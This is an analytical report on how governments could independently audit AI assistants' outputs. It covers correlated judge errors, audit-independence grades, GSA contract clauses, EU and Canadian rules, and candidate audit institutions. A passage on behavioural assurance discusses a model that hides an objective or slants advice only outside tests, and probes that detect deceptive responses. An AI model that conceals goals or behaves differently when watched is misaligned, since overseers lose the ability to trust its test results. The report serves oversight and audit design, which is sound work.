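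Some evidence suggests that models fail in distinctive ways. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, on coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini became more permissive and Claude remained strict. Models that differ in strictness can still share blind spots, so frequent disagreement between two checkers does not prove that their errors are independent.

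### When a model scores its own family's work

A checker may also favour text from its own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own answers, even after adjusting for quality. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *UDA* (2025), models scored their own answers anywhere from 38% below to 90% above other judges' scores. An operator therefore has to measure this bias for each model. Comparing raw scores is not enough, since the family's answers may really be better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains.

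Shared errors can also lead a judge to favour an assistant, even when the judge has no preference for its style. If both make the same error, the judge marks the assistant's answer as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the correct answer as wrong. A department that uses one bidder's model to score all the bids could therefore choose the wrong assistant.

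### Programs that failed together

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Some safety systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and use the majority's output. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

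Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The students had not copied one another, and the shared faults that the researchers analysed all involved students from both universities. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They studied one small program and concluded only that having several versions may help less than theory predicts.

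*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The paper traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. If official guidance is ambiguous, every checker may likewise misread it in the same way, and rewriting the guidance could help more than adding a checker.

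Voting still reduced failures, from 387 in a million tests for an average program to 131 for an average group of three. This is consistent with Kohli's result, because Ron and colleagues compared groups with the average program, while Kohli compared the panel with its best member. Voting is more useful to an operator that does not yet know which of its checkers is best.

### Three grades and the weakest link

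An audit can lack independence for reasons other than technical overlap. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit of an AI system from 0 to 3 on each of three questions.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does it share with the audited system? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or the people who run it | Model, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | The system itself, because the evidence is its own account |
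| 1 | A second team under the same managers | Some tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | Whoever runs the system, or the supplier |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud provider | The supplier, if it invents a record before signing it |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and it gets its data separately | Only someone who breaks the attested hardware |

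The overall grade is the lowest of the three. They argue that anyone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat the audit in only one way. A controlled auditor will sign any report, a checking model similar to the one it checks will miss the same errors, and altered records can support any account of what happened. If a supplier will not disclose which model its product uses, the second grade cannot exceed 1.

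A state body with strong legal powers that runs the supplier's model on the supplier's logs would score 3 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade would be 0. If the only evidence were the system's output about itself, its evidence score would also be 0.

### A duplicate invoice and a rewritten log

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the grades with an AI agent that checks a company's invoices against its orders and delivery receipts. In one case, the agent misses a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. In another, someone who runs the system rewrites its log of exceptions afterwards. The table shows their model's probability that an audit finds and reports each fault. The three scores are in the order used above. The second row applies their formula to the state body.

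| Audit | Scores | Grade | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, supplier's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 0% |
| State body, same model, supplier's logs | 3, 0, 1 | 0 | 9.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 90% |
| State-appointed auditor, different model and fixed rules, supplier's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
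| Internal team, different model and fixed rules, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Outside firm, different model, witnessed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 90% |
| Outside firm, different model and fixed rules, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 90% | 90% |

These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose rather than measured, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it finds. The 5.9% in the first row could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible values. The zeros in the last column depend less on the chosen values, because an auditor who has only a rewritten log has nothing to compare it with. The same is true of the fixed rules in the invoice case, since a program that compares every invoice with its order and receipt will find the duplicate each time.

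### How well the weakest-link rule holds up

The table also shows problems with the rule. The internal team with a different model has grade 1, and its weaker result is 60%. The outside firm without fixed rules has grade 2 but finds the duplicate invoice only 45.8% of the time. Another audit with grade 1 never finds the rewritten log. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that the overall grade hides such differences and require auditors to publish all three scores.

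The rule also treats a score of 2 for control as equivalent to a 2 for shared components, though nobody has shown that the two offer similar protection. Dividing one of the scales into finer steps would change the overall grades even if the audits stayed the same.

Ghanem and Al-Bander compared the rule of using the lowest score with alternatives across all 64 combinations of scores. Averaging the scores gave an audit more credit than their model justified in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the lowest score. Multiplying the scores did so in 16% of cases and ranked audits slightly better, but it gave too little credit more often. They keep the lowest score mainly because it is easy to read and shows which part of the audit is weakest.

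Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, raised a different objection. Their model implies that similar checkers all miss some of the same errors, so adding more cannot lower the joint miss rate below a floor. Toeda showed that the same data on pairs also fit a model without a floor. With nine checkers, the joint miss rate would be 4.6% under the model with a floor and 0.9% under the one without. Only tests with three or more checkers can show which model is right. Chen's 17 maths problems are at least consistent with a floor.

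The measured correlations also suggest that the scale gives too much credit for changing vendors. The values behind the table imply a correlation of about 0.68 between different versions of a vendor's model and 0.44 between models from different vendors. Kohli's corresponding averages were 0.44 and 0.39, a much smaller gap, although the same-family average came from only two pairs.

Finally, the model includes no penalty for false alarms. The earlier checker examined 1,000 claims and passed 5 faulty ones and about 902 sound ones. If a second checker misses the same 5 and wrongly blocks 5% of the sound claims, the share of faulty claims among those released rises from 0.55% to 0.58%, and officials have 45 more false alarms to clear.

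The weakest-link rule makes the most sense when someone may be trying to deceive the auditor. It is stricter than necessary for ordinary mistakes, because even a second run of the same model can catch some of them. A grade of 0 therefore means the audit cannot be called independent, although it may still find errors.

### What legal control leaves unsolved

Legal control of the audit layer lets officials choose an independent checker, but it does not make the checker independent. A government can own the servers, employ the reviewers and write the law that governs the layer, and still check a model with a nearly identical one. Moving a foreign model to a national data centre does not change which errors it misses.

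A national model may not solve the problem either. If the government makes it by retraining an open-weight model, and the supplier built its product on the same base, the national model and the product could share many errors. The operator therefore needs to know which model is behind every product it audits, including rebranded products. Otherwise an agency that switches models could unknowingly choose the one the checker uses.

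### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it may still share with the audited model | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vendor's model | Training text, documents and search tools | Finds some different errors | The benefit varies widely between pairs |
| An open-weight model run by the state | The same, and perhaps a base model | The operator controls the version and can examine its internals | Needs hardware and skilled staff |
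| Fixed rules | The data they read and errors in the specification | Give the same verdict every time | Check only what someone has written a rule for |
| Human re-checking | Difficulty with the same questions | Can use knowledge outside the files | Slow |

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) most directly tests using another vendor's model as the checker. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. One review by the same model, in a fresh session, found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding a second review by Claude raised the total to 64, while adding a review by GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85.

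Part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Song also used a program to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and did not check the matches by hand. A cheaper model from a third company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. An operator should therefore look for accurate checkers first, then choose the one that shares the fewest errors with the assistant.

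With an open-weight model, the operator can prevent unannounced updates and rerun old checks. The operator can also train a small classifier, known as a probe, that uses the numbers inside the model as it reads a claim to estimate whether the claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues found that both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their answers, and 9.1% when judged by probes. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were just as correlated.

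The team also trained a detector to find false claims among those that both models had accepted. It ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time on familiar material, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets. Guessing would give 50%. The detector worked as well with one model's internals as with both. An operator could therefore use the detector on its own checker even if the assistant's supplier reveals nothing, but would have to train it on government documents.

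Fixed rules suit checks with an exact answer. In the heating case, a program that compared the date of each cited document with the newest version on file would have caught the old eligibility rule, even if every language model had missed it. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, however, that a program reading a log through the same faulty connection as the assistant will inherit the fault.

Human reviewers share no software with the assistant, but they can lose their independence by seeing the automatic checker's verdict first or asking a similar chatbot for help. They are most useful where the automatic checks are weakest. An operator could run fixed rules and a second vendor's model on every claim, then have people check the claims that a decision depends on and a random sample of those that passed. The operator could estimate an error rate from that sample without assuming anything about how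 correlated the models are.

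## The access and legal powers the operator needs

An operator needs a complete list of outputs to draw a random sample of them, and the agency or its supplier holds that list. Other checks require things only the supplier can provide, such as an old version of a model. Suppliers resist some of these requests much more than others, so an operator should know which checks it could still do if a supplier refused.

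### What each check requires

| Check | Access required | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist, and do the sums add up? | Outputs only | Catalogues and published data are enough |
| Does the source support the claim? | Outputs and the cited documents | Many government sources are unpublished |
| Which documents did the model use or leave out? | Full logs | The finished text looks the same either way |
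| How often does the system err? | Full logs | The sample must include outputs that nobody complained about |
| Did an update change the answers? | Fixed model versions | The operator has to put the same questions to both versions |
| How sure was the model? | Token probabilities, or repeated questions to a fixed version | The wording may sound surer than the model was |
| Where should reviewers look first? | Supplier test results | The supplier already knows some of the model's weak points |
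| Did the named model produce this output? | Model weights for a replay, or attestation | Tests from outside can only suggest an answer |
| Does the model behave differently during tests? | Model internals | Its test answers would look normal |

An operator that sees only outputs could have caught the invented books cited in Deloitte's welfare report, but it could not have established that a language model had been used on the footnotes.

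The operator also needs the power to decide what agencies and suppliers record, as well as the right to see it, because access is useless if nobody kept the records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity for independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. The paper counts an organisation's record-keeping as part of this capacity, and notes that developers often regard documentation as slow and optional.

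### What outputs alone cannot establish

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examine the limits of judging a model by its outputs. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. No number of passed tests can prove this, because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one.

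Seth and Sankarapu compare 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments on a five-level scale of access, which starts with outputs and rises through documentation to a model's internals. For each instrument, they estimate the access that its accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent testers can normally get, and they call the difference the "audit gap". Each of the seven instruments they discuss most closely has a gap for at least one of its claims. The ratings depend partly on judgement, though Seth and Sankarapu report that the overall result holds under plausible changes to the contested ratings.

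This is less of a problem for an audit of outputs than for a safety audit. If a briefing misstates who can claim the heating grant, it is wrong whatever happened inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to measure bias and robustness, or to show that a model has a particular ability.

It is difficult to guarantee something about every output, for instance that an agency's assistant never slants advice in favour of the company that made it, because a model might do this in real work but not in tests. The operator can instead sample real briefings after release, since nothing in the original requests marks them as tests. A random sample can put an upper limit on how often recognisable slant occurs, although reviewers may miss subtle slant.

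Access to a model's internals can add evidence. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-alarm rate. If deception is rare, most flags would still be false alarms, and the probes might do worse on unfamiliar material, as the detector built by Gorbett and colleagues did. Seth and Sankarapu concede that methods for examining internals are not yet mature enough to close the gap. A government could reasonably ask for this access in its most sensitive uses, but it can start checking claims without it.

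### The American contract clause

The US General Services Administration has tried to secure some of this access through its contracts. This year it published two drafts and a final version of its clause 552.239-7001.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was the broadest. It gave the government ownership of its prompts, the model's outputs and the logs. Contractors had to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system used in the work. The systems had to summarise their intermediate steps and link to the sources they used, with relevant excerpts. The draft also banned foreign AI and gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose".

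After objections from industry, GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June. It applied where a language model would process government data, with exceptions for common products such as word processors. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* explains that GSA limited the licence to the work in the contract and replaced the ban on foreign AI with protections against control by foreign governments. Contractors now had up to 120 days after starting work to disclose their models, unless the contract set another date.

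Many contractors still objected, mainly because they resell or build on models that other companies make. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that its members could not promise 30 days' notice of a change when they might learn of it only from the model company's release notes. They also had no access to the internal documentation GSA wanted. The Coalition called the requirement that a model "must be truthful" unachievable because every language model makes factual errors.

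It also objected to logging, arguing that contractors who use AI as a general office tool would have to record every use by every employee. Software can do this automatically, though it would be unworkable by hand. The objection about leverage is harder to answer, because a small contractor cannot rewrite a large AI company's standard terms. The Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate with those companies itself and publish a list of the ones that accept its terms, which seems sensible.

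GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, after receiving more than 75 comments on the June draft. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause is a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its usual purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October and remains policy unless GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The government may test the model's truthfulness and suspend its use at any time.

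### Useful terms and missing rights

| Term | Use to an output auditor | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of data (both drafts) | The agency can pass prompts and outputs to the operator | Contractors objected that it could extend to their own material |
| Disclosure of models (both drafts) | Shows whether the checker uses the same model | Can come months after work begins |
| Summary of intermediate steps (final clause) | Shows which sources the system retrieved | Covers only what the system performs and records |
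| Notice of harmful changes (final clause) | Prompts the operator to remeasure error rates | Due seven days after the contractor identifies the change |
| Access to a replacement model (final clause) | Allows a comparison with the old model | Contractors need only make reasonable efforts |
| Government benchmarks (final clause) | Test the system that officials actually use | Contractors need only make best efforts to provide the tools |
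| Incident reports (both drafts) | Alert the operator that someone may have altered records | Cover security incidents, not false outputs |

GSA responded to the complaint about ownership by excluding contractors' underlying material from the definition of outputs, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The contractor must make the replacement model available at least 30 days before retiring a major version, or 15 days before retiring a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that this requirement is weaker when another company controls the model. The contractor then only has to pass on the retirement notice within five business days and do its best to provide the replacement as soon as it becomes available. Zava also notes that testing tools can be withdrawn along with models. Anthropic gave customers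 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet on 30 November, the same day OpenAI planned to shut down its own evaluation service.

One term could destroy evidence. When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data, including search indexes and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Without the index, an auditor could not rerun a search to check whether the system had overlooked a critical evaluation. The operator should therefore get its own copy of the logs and the index before the contractor deletes them.

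Even the March draft gave the government no right to see token probabilities or model weights, or to keep using an old version of a model after the evaluation period ended. It didn't require contractors to report false outputs they discovered. Contractors would send change notices to the agency's contracting officer, so an operator elsewhere in government would depend on that officer to forward them.

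### Dossiers, model changes and deference to audit

American courts review an agency's action based on the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons for the action. Caputo proposes requiring agencies to include in this record a Model and System Dossier on each AI system.

Caputo adds a "material-model-change trigger", a test for when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies. An update that met the test would require legal process, as an amendment to the written rule would. Caputo also proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems for quality, fairness and accuracy. This "deference to audit" would replace deference to an agency's expertise, which the Supreme Court partly ended in 2024.

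The legal process the trigger would require can be slow. Caputo describes a recent revision of an American air-quality standard that took three years and 700,000 public comments to change one number. If every software update set off a process like that, agencies would probably stop updating their software.

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI assistant to draft 1,000 decisions a day on heating grants, and officials approve nearly all of them. The written rules do not count rent from a lodger as income. Then the supplier updates the model, and the new version starts counting that rent.

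The agency has 400 old applications for which it knows the right decision. The old model gets 380 of them right, and so does the new one:

accuracy before = 380 ÷ 400 = 95%

accuracy after = (380 + 8 − 8) ÷ 400 = 95%

The update has corrected eight errors and introduced eight new ones, all refusals of people with lodgers. Only ten of the 400 applicants have lodgers, so the model now wrongly refuses eight of the ten. Overall accuracy is unchanged, so a dossier that reported only that figure would not show the problem. The dossier should also list the 16 decisions that changed and break the errors down by type of applicant.

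The update should meet Caputo's test because it changes who gets the grant. But the agency never wanted a new rule on lodgers, so it should go back to the old model instead of consulting the public on the change. The test would be most useful as a reason to delay an update until someone has compared the two versions. The agency can do that only if its contract lets it choose when to switch.

Notice after the fact would come too late. If the contractor identified the change on the first day and took the full seven days GSA's clause allows, the agency would draft 7,000 decisions before it was notified. At the rate in the test set (8 ÷ 400 = 2%), about 140 of them would be wrongful refusals. A contractor that looked only at overall accuracy might never identify the change.

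Someone also has to decide which updates count as material. If a single changed decision is enough, almost every update will qualify, while a limit based on overall accuracy would let this one through. A better test would be whether the update treats a recognisable group differently under the same written rules. The agency should not decide this alone, since it would have to do the extra work if the update were material.

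Deference to audits has a similar timing problem. If a court reviews a refusal from the third day, the agency's latest audit will describe a model that is no longer running. Courts should therefore stop deferring after each update that could affect decisions, until the agency has audited the new version. Deference also makes more sense in a challenge to the whole system than in one person's appeal. If someone is wrongly refused a grant, it doesn't help them that 95% of other decisions were right, whereas checking that one output would show that the assistant had misapplied the rules.

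### European and Canadian duties

The EU's AI Act sets duties by level of risk. Verma and colleagues list social welfare systems among its high-risk uses, for which suppliers must provide technical documentation and automatic logging. A public body that uses such a system is a "deployer". Under Article 26, it must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

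These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Even then, the Act will not generally require a log to contain the full prompt, the retrieved passages or the output. It requires logs to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system, and those records might not be enough to investigate a false claim.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. A department first completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as outside review before launch and a final decision made by a human.

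| | GSA clause | EU AI Act | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature | High-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for benefits | Systems that make or support administrative decisions |
| Records | Summaries of the steps that the system records | Automatic logs | Documentation of the system's decisions |
| Response to changes | Notice of harmful changes, and time to test a replacement | New assessment after a substantial modification | Updated impact assessment when the system's functions or scope change |
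| Access for checking | Government may run its own benchmarks | Regulators may demand documents and data, and source code as a last resort | Government may test proprietary components and authorise outside auditors |

The Canadian right to bring in outside auditors is closest to what an operator needs, but the directive doesn't cover every use of AI. The heating briefing would probably fall outside both the directive and the EU's high-risk category, because it informs a minister's policy choice and does not decide anyone's claim. GSA's clause could cover the assistant that wrote the briefing.

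None of the three requires anyone to check whether individual outputs are true. The American clause allows the government to test truthfulness but does not oblige it to. The EU Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy for the system as a whole, and the people overseeing it must be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act does not specify how to verify that overseers can do this. Canada's directive requires departments to validate the data that goes into a system and monitor its results, which could expose many errors without anyone comparing a claim with its source.

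Lawmakers may have good reason to avoid a duty to check everything, given how many reviewers it would take. They could instead require checks on a random sample and on every claim that a serious decision depends on. To enforce this, the law would have to allow the operator to:

- obtain logs and cited documents from any agency without its consent
- decide what agencies record and how long they keep it
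- receive suppliers' notices directly
- delay an update to a high-stakes system until someone has tested it
- publish error rates, even if the agency objects

### Personal data, classified material and trade secrets

A log of benefit decisions contains names, incomes and sometimes medical details. European data protection law requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need for their purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. An auditor would prefer to keep everything, in case someone appeals or a fault is discovered years later. A log deleted at the Act's six-month minimum would be unavailable to a claimant who appeals after eight months.

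Privacy rules can make a log useless for checking what an AI system wrote. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, GSA's June draft required audit logs that tracked processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". An investigator with only such a log could see when the assistant handled a claim, but not what it wrote. If the contractor's log has to leave out the text, the agency needs a second log that includes it.

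The agency could encrypt that log and open only the records that the operator selects or a claimant disputes. For contractors, GSA's March draft required the system to log each time a person looked at government data and why. The same rule should apply to the operator's reviewers.

The agency can delete the text of old records without breaking the tamper-proof log if it leaves their hashes in the Merkle tree, so the remaining records can still be verified. It should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and delete that number with the text. Otherwise someone could hash guesses, such as every claimant's name with every possible decision, until one matched the stored hash.

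A central log of every ministry's prompts would reveal the government's non-public priorities or methods, even if no single record were secret. GSA's final clause includes records that are revealing in combination in its definition of "government usage context", and foreign intelligence services would badly want such a log. It would be safer for each agency to hold its own text and send the operator only hashes and totals, while reviewers visit to examine the sample. For classified work, the operator would also need a copy of the model on the secure network, since its questions could not leave that network for a supplier's ordinary service.

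Trade secrets matter most for checks that involve the model's internals. The June draft exempted them from the documentation that contractors had to provide, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An operator can often avoid disputes over trade secrets, because checking a claim against its source reveals nothing about how the model works. When the operator does need protected material, it could inspect the material under a confidentiality agreement or run its tests on attested hardware. The EU's approach to source code is a good example to follow, since regulators may demand the code only when other evidence has proved insufficient.

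The government also has reason to keep its benchmark questions secret, because contractors who see them could more easily train a model to pass. The March draft did not require it to disclose them. But a supplier that never sees the questions cannot challenge a mistaken answer key, and Artificial Analysis has had to correct errors in its own test. To allow such challenges, the operator could retire some questions each year and release them with the supplier's answers.

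### Foreign suppliers and consultants' reports

A national law gives an operator little power over a supplier with no staff or property in the country. The supplier may also have to obey another government. American law, for example, allows courts to order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. According to Venable, the June draft of GSA's clause was meant to protect American government data from the same danger, by preventing any foreign government from compelling its disclosure.

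Few other governments could demand equivalent protection from the American companies whose models they use. But these governments can still make access a condition of the contract, keep the logs and encryption keys in their own country, and withhold payment if the supplier refuses to cooperate. A small country might get better terms by negotiating jointly with several others, much as the Coalition wants GSA to negotiate on behalf of its contractors.

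GSA's clause has another gap, which affects consultants' reports. The March draft required contractors to disclose all AI used in performing the contract, including a tool a consultant used for footnotes. The final clause does not apply when a contractor uses AI only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A department could therefore include the clause in a contract like the one for Australia's welfare review and get no information about how the consultant used AI.

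The EU AI Act's disclosure rule for published text may not help much either. It requires a deployer to disclose that AI generated a text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A consulting firm could plausibly claim to have done both, even if its reviewer never opened the sources.

The operator can check whether a cited source exists without knowing who or what wrote the footnote. It could therefore run the same checks on every report a department buys, including those written without AI. To make this easier, the department could withhold the final payment until the consultant supplies a copy of each cited page.

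## Which institutions could operate the layer

An operator with all of these powers could read any department's AI records, delay its software updates and publish its mistakes. A government might hesitate to give one institution so much power, but it can divide the work because the layer involves three different jobs.

### Three jobs

Operating the layer involves three jobs. The first is running the checks day to day, which means keeping the logs, reviewing flagged claims and deciding whether to release or hold an output. The second is auditing those checks by rechecking claims that passed and planting known errors. The third is setting the criteria, such as what counts as a faulty claim and how many errors are too many.

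An operator that sets its own criteria can report better results even if its work hasn't improved. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are faulty, and 15 of those accurately repeat an outdated document, as the heating briefing did. If the operator decides that a claim is sound whenever it matches its source, the reported error rate drops from 5% to 3.5%.

Auditing the checks takes far fewer people than running them. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the checker passed about 907, of which five (0.55%) were faulty. To measure that share to within a quarter of a percentage point, an auditor would need to recheck about 3,360 passed claims. At six minutes per claim and five hours a day, this would take one person 67 working days. Ten full-time reviewers together work about 2,400 days a year, so a yearly audit would add less than 3% to the reviewing work, and a quarterly one about 11%.

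### The self-review problem

Auditors who have to judge their own earlier work face what accountants' ethical codes call a "self-review threat". A body that approved a briefing has a reason not to find fault with it later. It may also miss the fault, because whatever misled its reviewers the first time could mislead them again.

Suppose an operator receives 100 faulty claims, and its reviewers catch 80 and miss 20. A separate team that is equally good but makes unrelated mistakes would find about 16 of the 20 missed faults. The original reviewers, rechecking their own work, might find only four. The operator would then report that it had caught 80 of 84 known faults, or 95%, when the true figure was 80%. With the separate team's check, it would report 80 of 96, or 83%.

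Independence rules limit what a national auditor can do. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, writes the standards for American government audits. Auditors lose their independence under these standards if they make management's decisions. If GAO decided whether each briefing could go to a minister or cabinet secretary, it could no longer audit those decisions.

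Some countries accept a weaker separation. Portugal's Court of Auditors approves large public contracts before they take effect and audits spending afterwards, with a different chamber for each task. The UK Statistics Authority oversees both the office that produces official statistics and the regulator that assesses them. The regulator has publicly criticised the statistics office, so separation within one institution can work. It requires the two halves to have different staff and the regulator to be free to publish.

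### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Appointment and funding | Access | Skills | Speed | Distance from the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own audit unit | The agency's head | Immediate | Knows the subject, may lack AI expertise | Same day | Almost none |
| Central digital agency | A minister | Good on platforms it runs | Strong in software | Same day | Some, but it may have built the tool |
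| Inspector general | Often the president, with the Senate's consent | Legal right to the agency's records | Investigation | Months | Moderate |
| Supreme audit institution (a country's top public auditor) | Varies, but the legislature usually votes the money | Legal right across government | Auditing, with some AI specialists | Often a year or more | Large |
| National AI institute | A minister | Largely by agreement with AI companies | Strongest on models | Weeks | Large, except from its own ministry |
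| New statutory office | Whatever the law provides | Whatever the law provides | Has to recruit | Slow to set up, then potentially fast | Potentially large |
| Private firm appointed by the state | A contract | Whatever the contract provides | Can hire quickly | Days or weeks | Depends on its other clients |

The candidate institutions that could check a briefing the same day are also the closest to the officials who wrote it. They could reasonably run the checks, but that closeness makes them poor choices for auditing those checks.

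Central digital agencies already do some of this work, as Singapore's GovTech does with Litmus and Sentinel. But Britain's Government Digital Service both built and checked GOV.UK Chat, so another body would have to audit the chatbot's 90% accuracy score before it could count as independent evidence.

### What an inspector general did in eight months

American inspectors general investigate their own departments and report to both the department's head and Congress. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how the department used chatbots in medical care and record-keeping. The investigation began on 14 October 2025, and the office finished analysing its evidence on 5 February 2026. Publishing the full report took longer than the investigation, until 11 June.

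In a memo published on 15 January, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the VA Office of Inspector General warned VA's health service of a possible risk to patients. According to MeriTalk, the service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI and relied on an "informal collaboration" between two officials.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Report Highlights Governance Issues With AI Chat Tools*, VA responded to the memo by improving communication between its patient safety centre and its AI officials, and by arranging for staff to report AI-related events through an existing safety system. An auditor of the layer could also issue early memos, since a fault in a live system may affect thousands of people before a full report comes out.

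The review examined how VA managed its chatbots but did not set up continuous checks of their outputs. An inspector general's office that ran such checks would face the self-review problem.

Inspectors general are also easy to fire. President Trump fired more than a dozen in January 2025, including the one at VA, without giving Congress the legally required notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. VA's office has still published critical findings under new leadership, which is encouraging, but outsiders cannot know which reviews a more secure inspector general would have started.

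### What national auditors have done with AI

GAO has about 3,000 employees and can examine almost any federal agency, but it works slowly. Its work on *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) ran from October 2024 to April 2026. GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies in depth and read 44 contracts and agreements. It found that none of the agencies systematically recorded lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to start doing so.

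GAO chose its cases partly from the December 2024 inventory of federal AI uses, the most complete available when it started work. The next inventory listed about twice as many uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had found even faster growth in generative AI, from 32 uses to 282 in a year at 11 agencies. An 18-month audit can still improve how agencies buy software, but its findings about any particular model will probably be out of date.

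Other national auditors have also focused on how agencies manage AI. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across 70 government organisations in 2024 and found that many had no risk assessment. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office judged the tax office's arrangements for governing AI only "partly effective". The Dutch court has sometimes gone further. In 2022 it tested nine government algorithms against a set of basic requirements, and six failed.

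An audit layer could copy the way Britain has long divided the work of finding errors in individual benefit decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions reviews a random sample of claims each year and estimates how much it overpaid and underpaid. The National Audit Office then examines those estimates when it audits the department's accounts. The office has declined to give the accounts a clean opinion every year since 1988–89 because of fraud and error. This suggests that an auditor can keep a problem visible for decades without being able to make a department fix it.

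### AI institutes, new offices and private firms

National AI institutes have the technical skills that most auditors lack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models, often before release, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Both depend heavily on voluntary cooperation from AI companies. Both also belong to ministries that want the AI industry to grow, so a minister could discourage them from publishing an awkward result.

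The two institutes would be more useful for setting technical criteria, such as how to measure a checker's false-alarm rate, because their main work doesn't show whether a benefits office's letter states the right rule. France shares scarce specialists through its digital regulation centre, PEReN, which employs data scientists to write software and run tests for several regulators. The regulators keep the legal powers and make the decisions. A similar team could serve a national auditor, an inspector general and a privacy regulator, so that each wouldn't have to hire its own.

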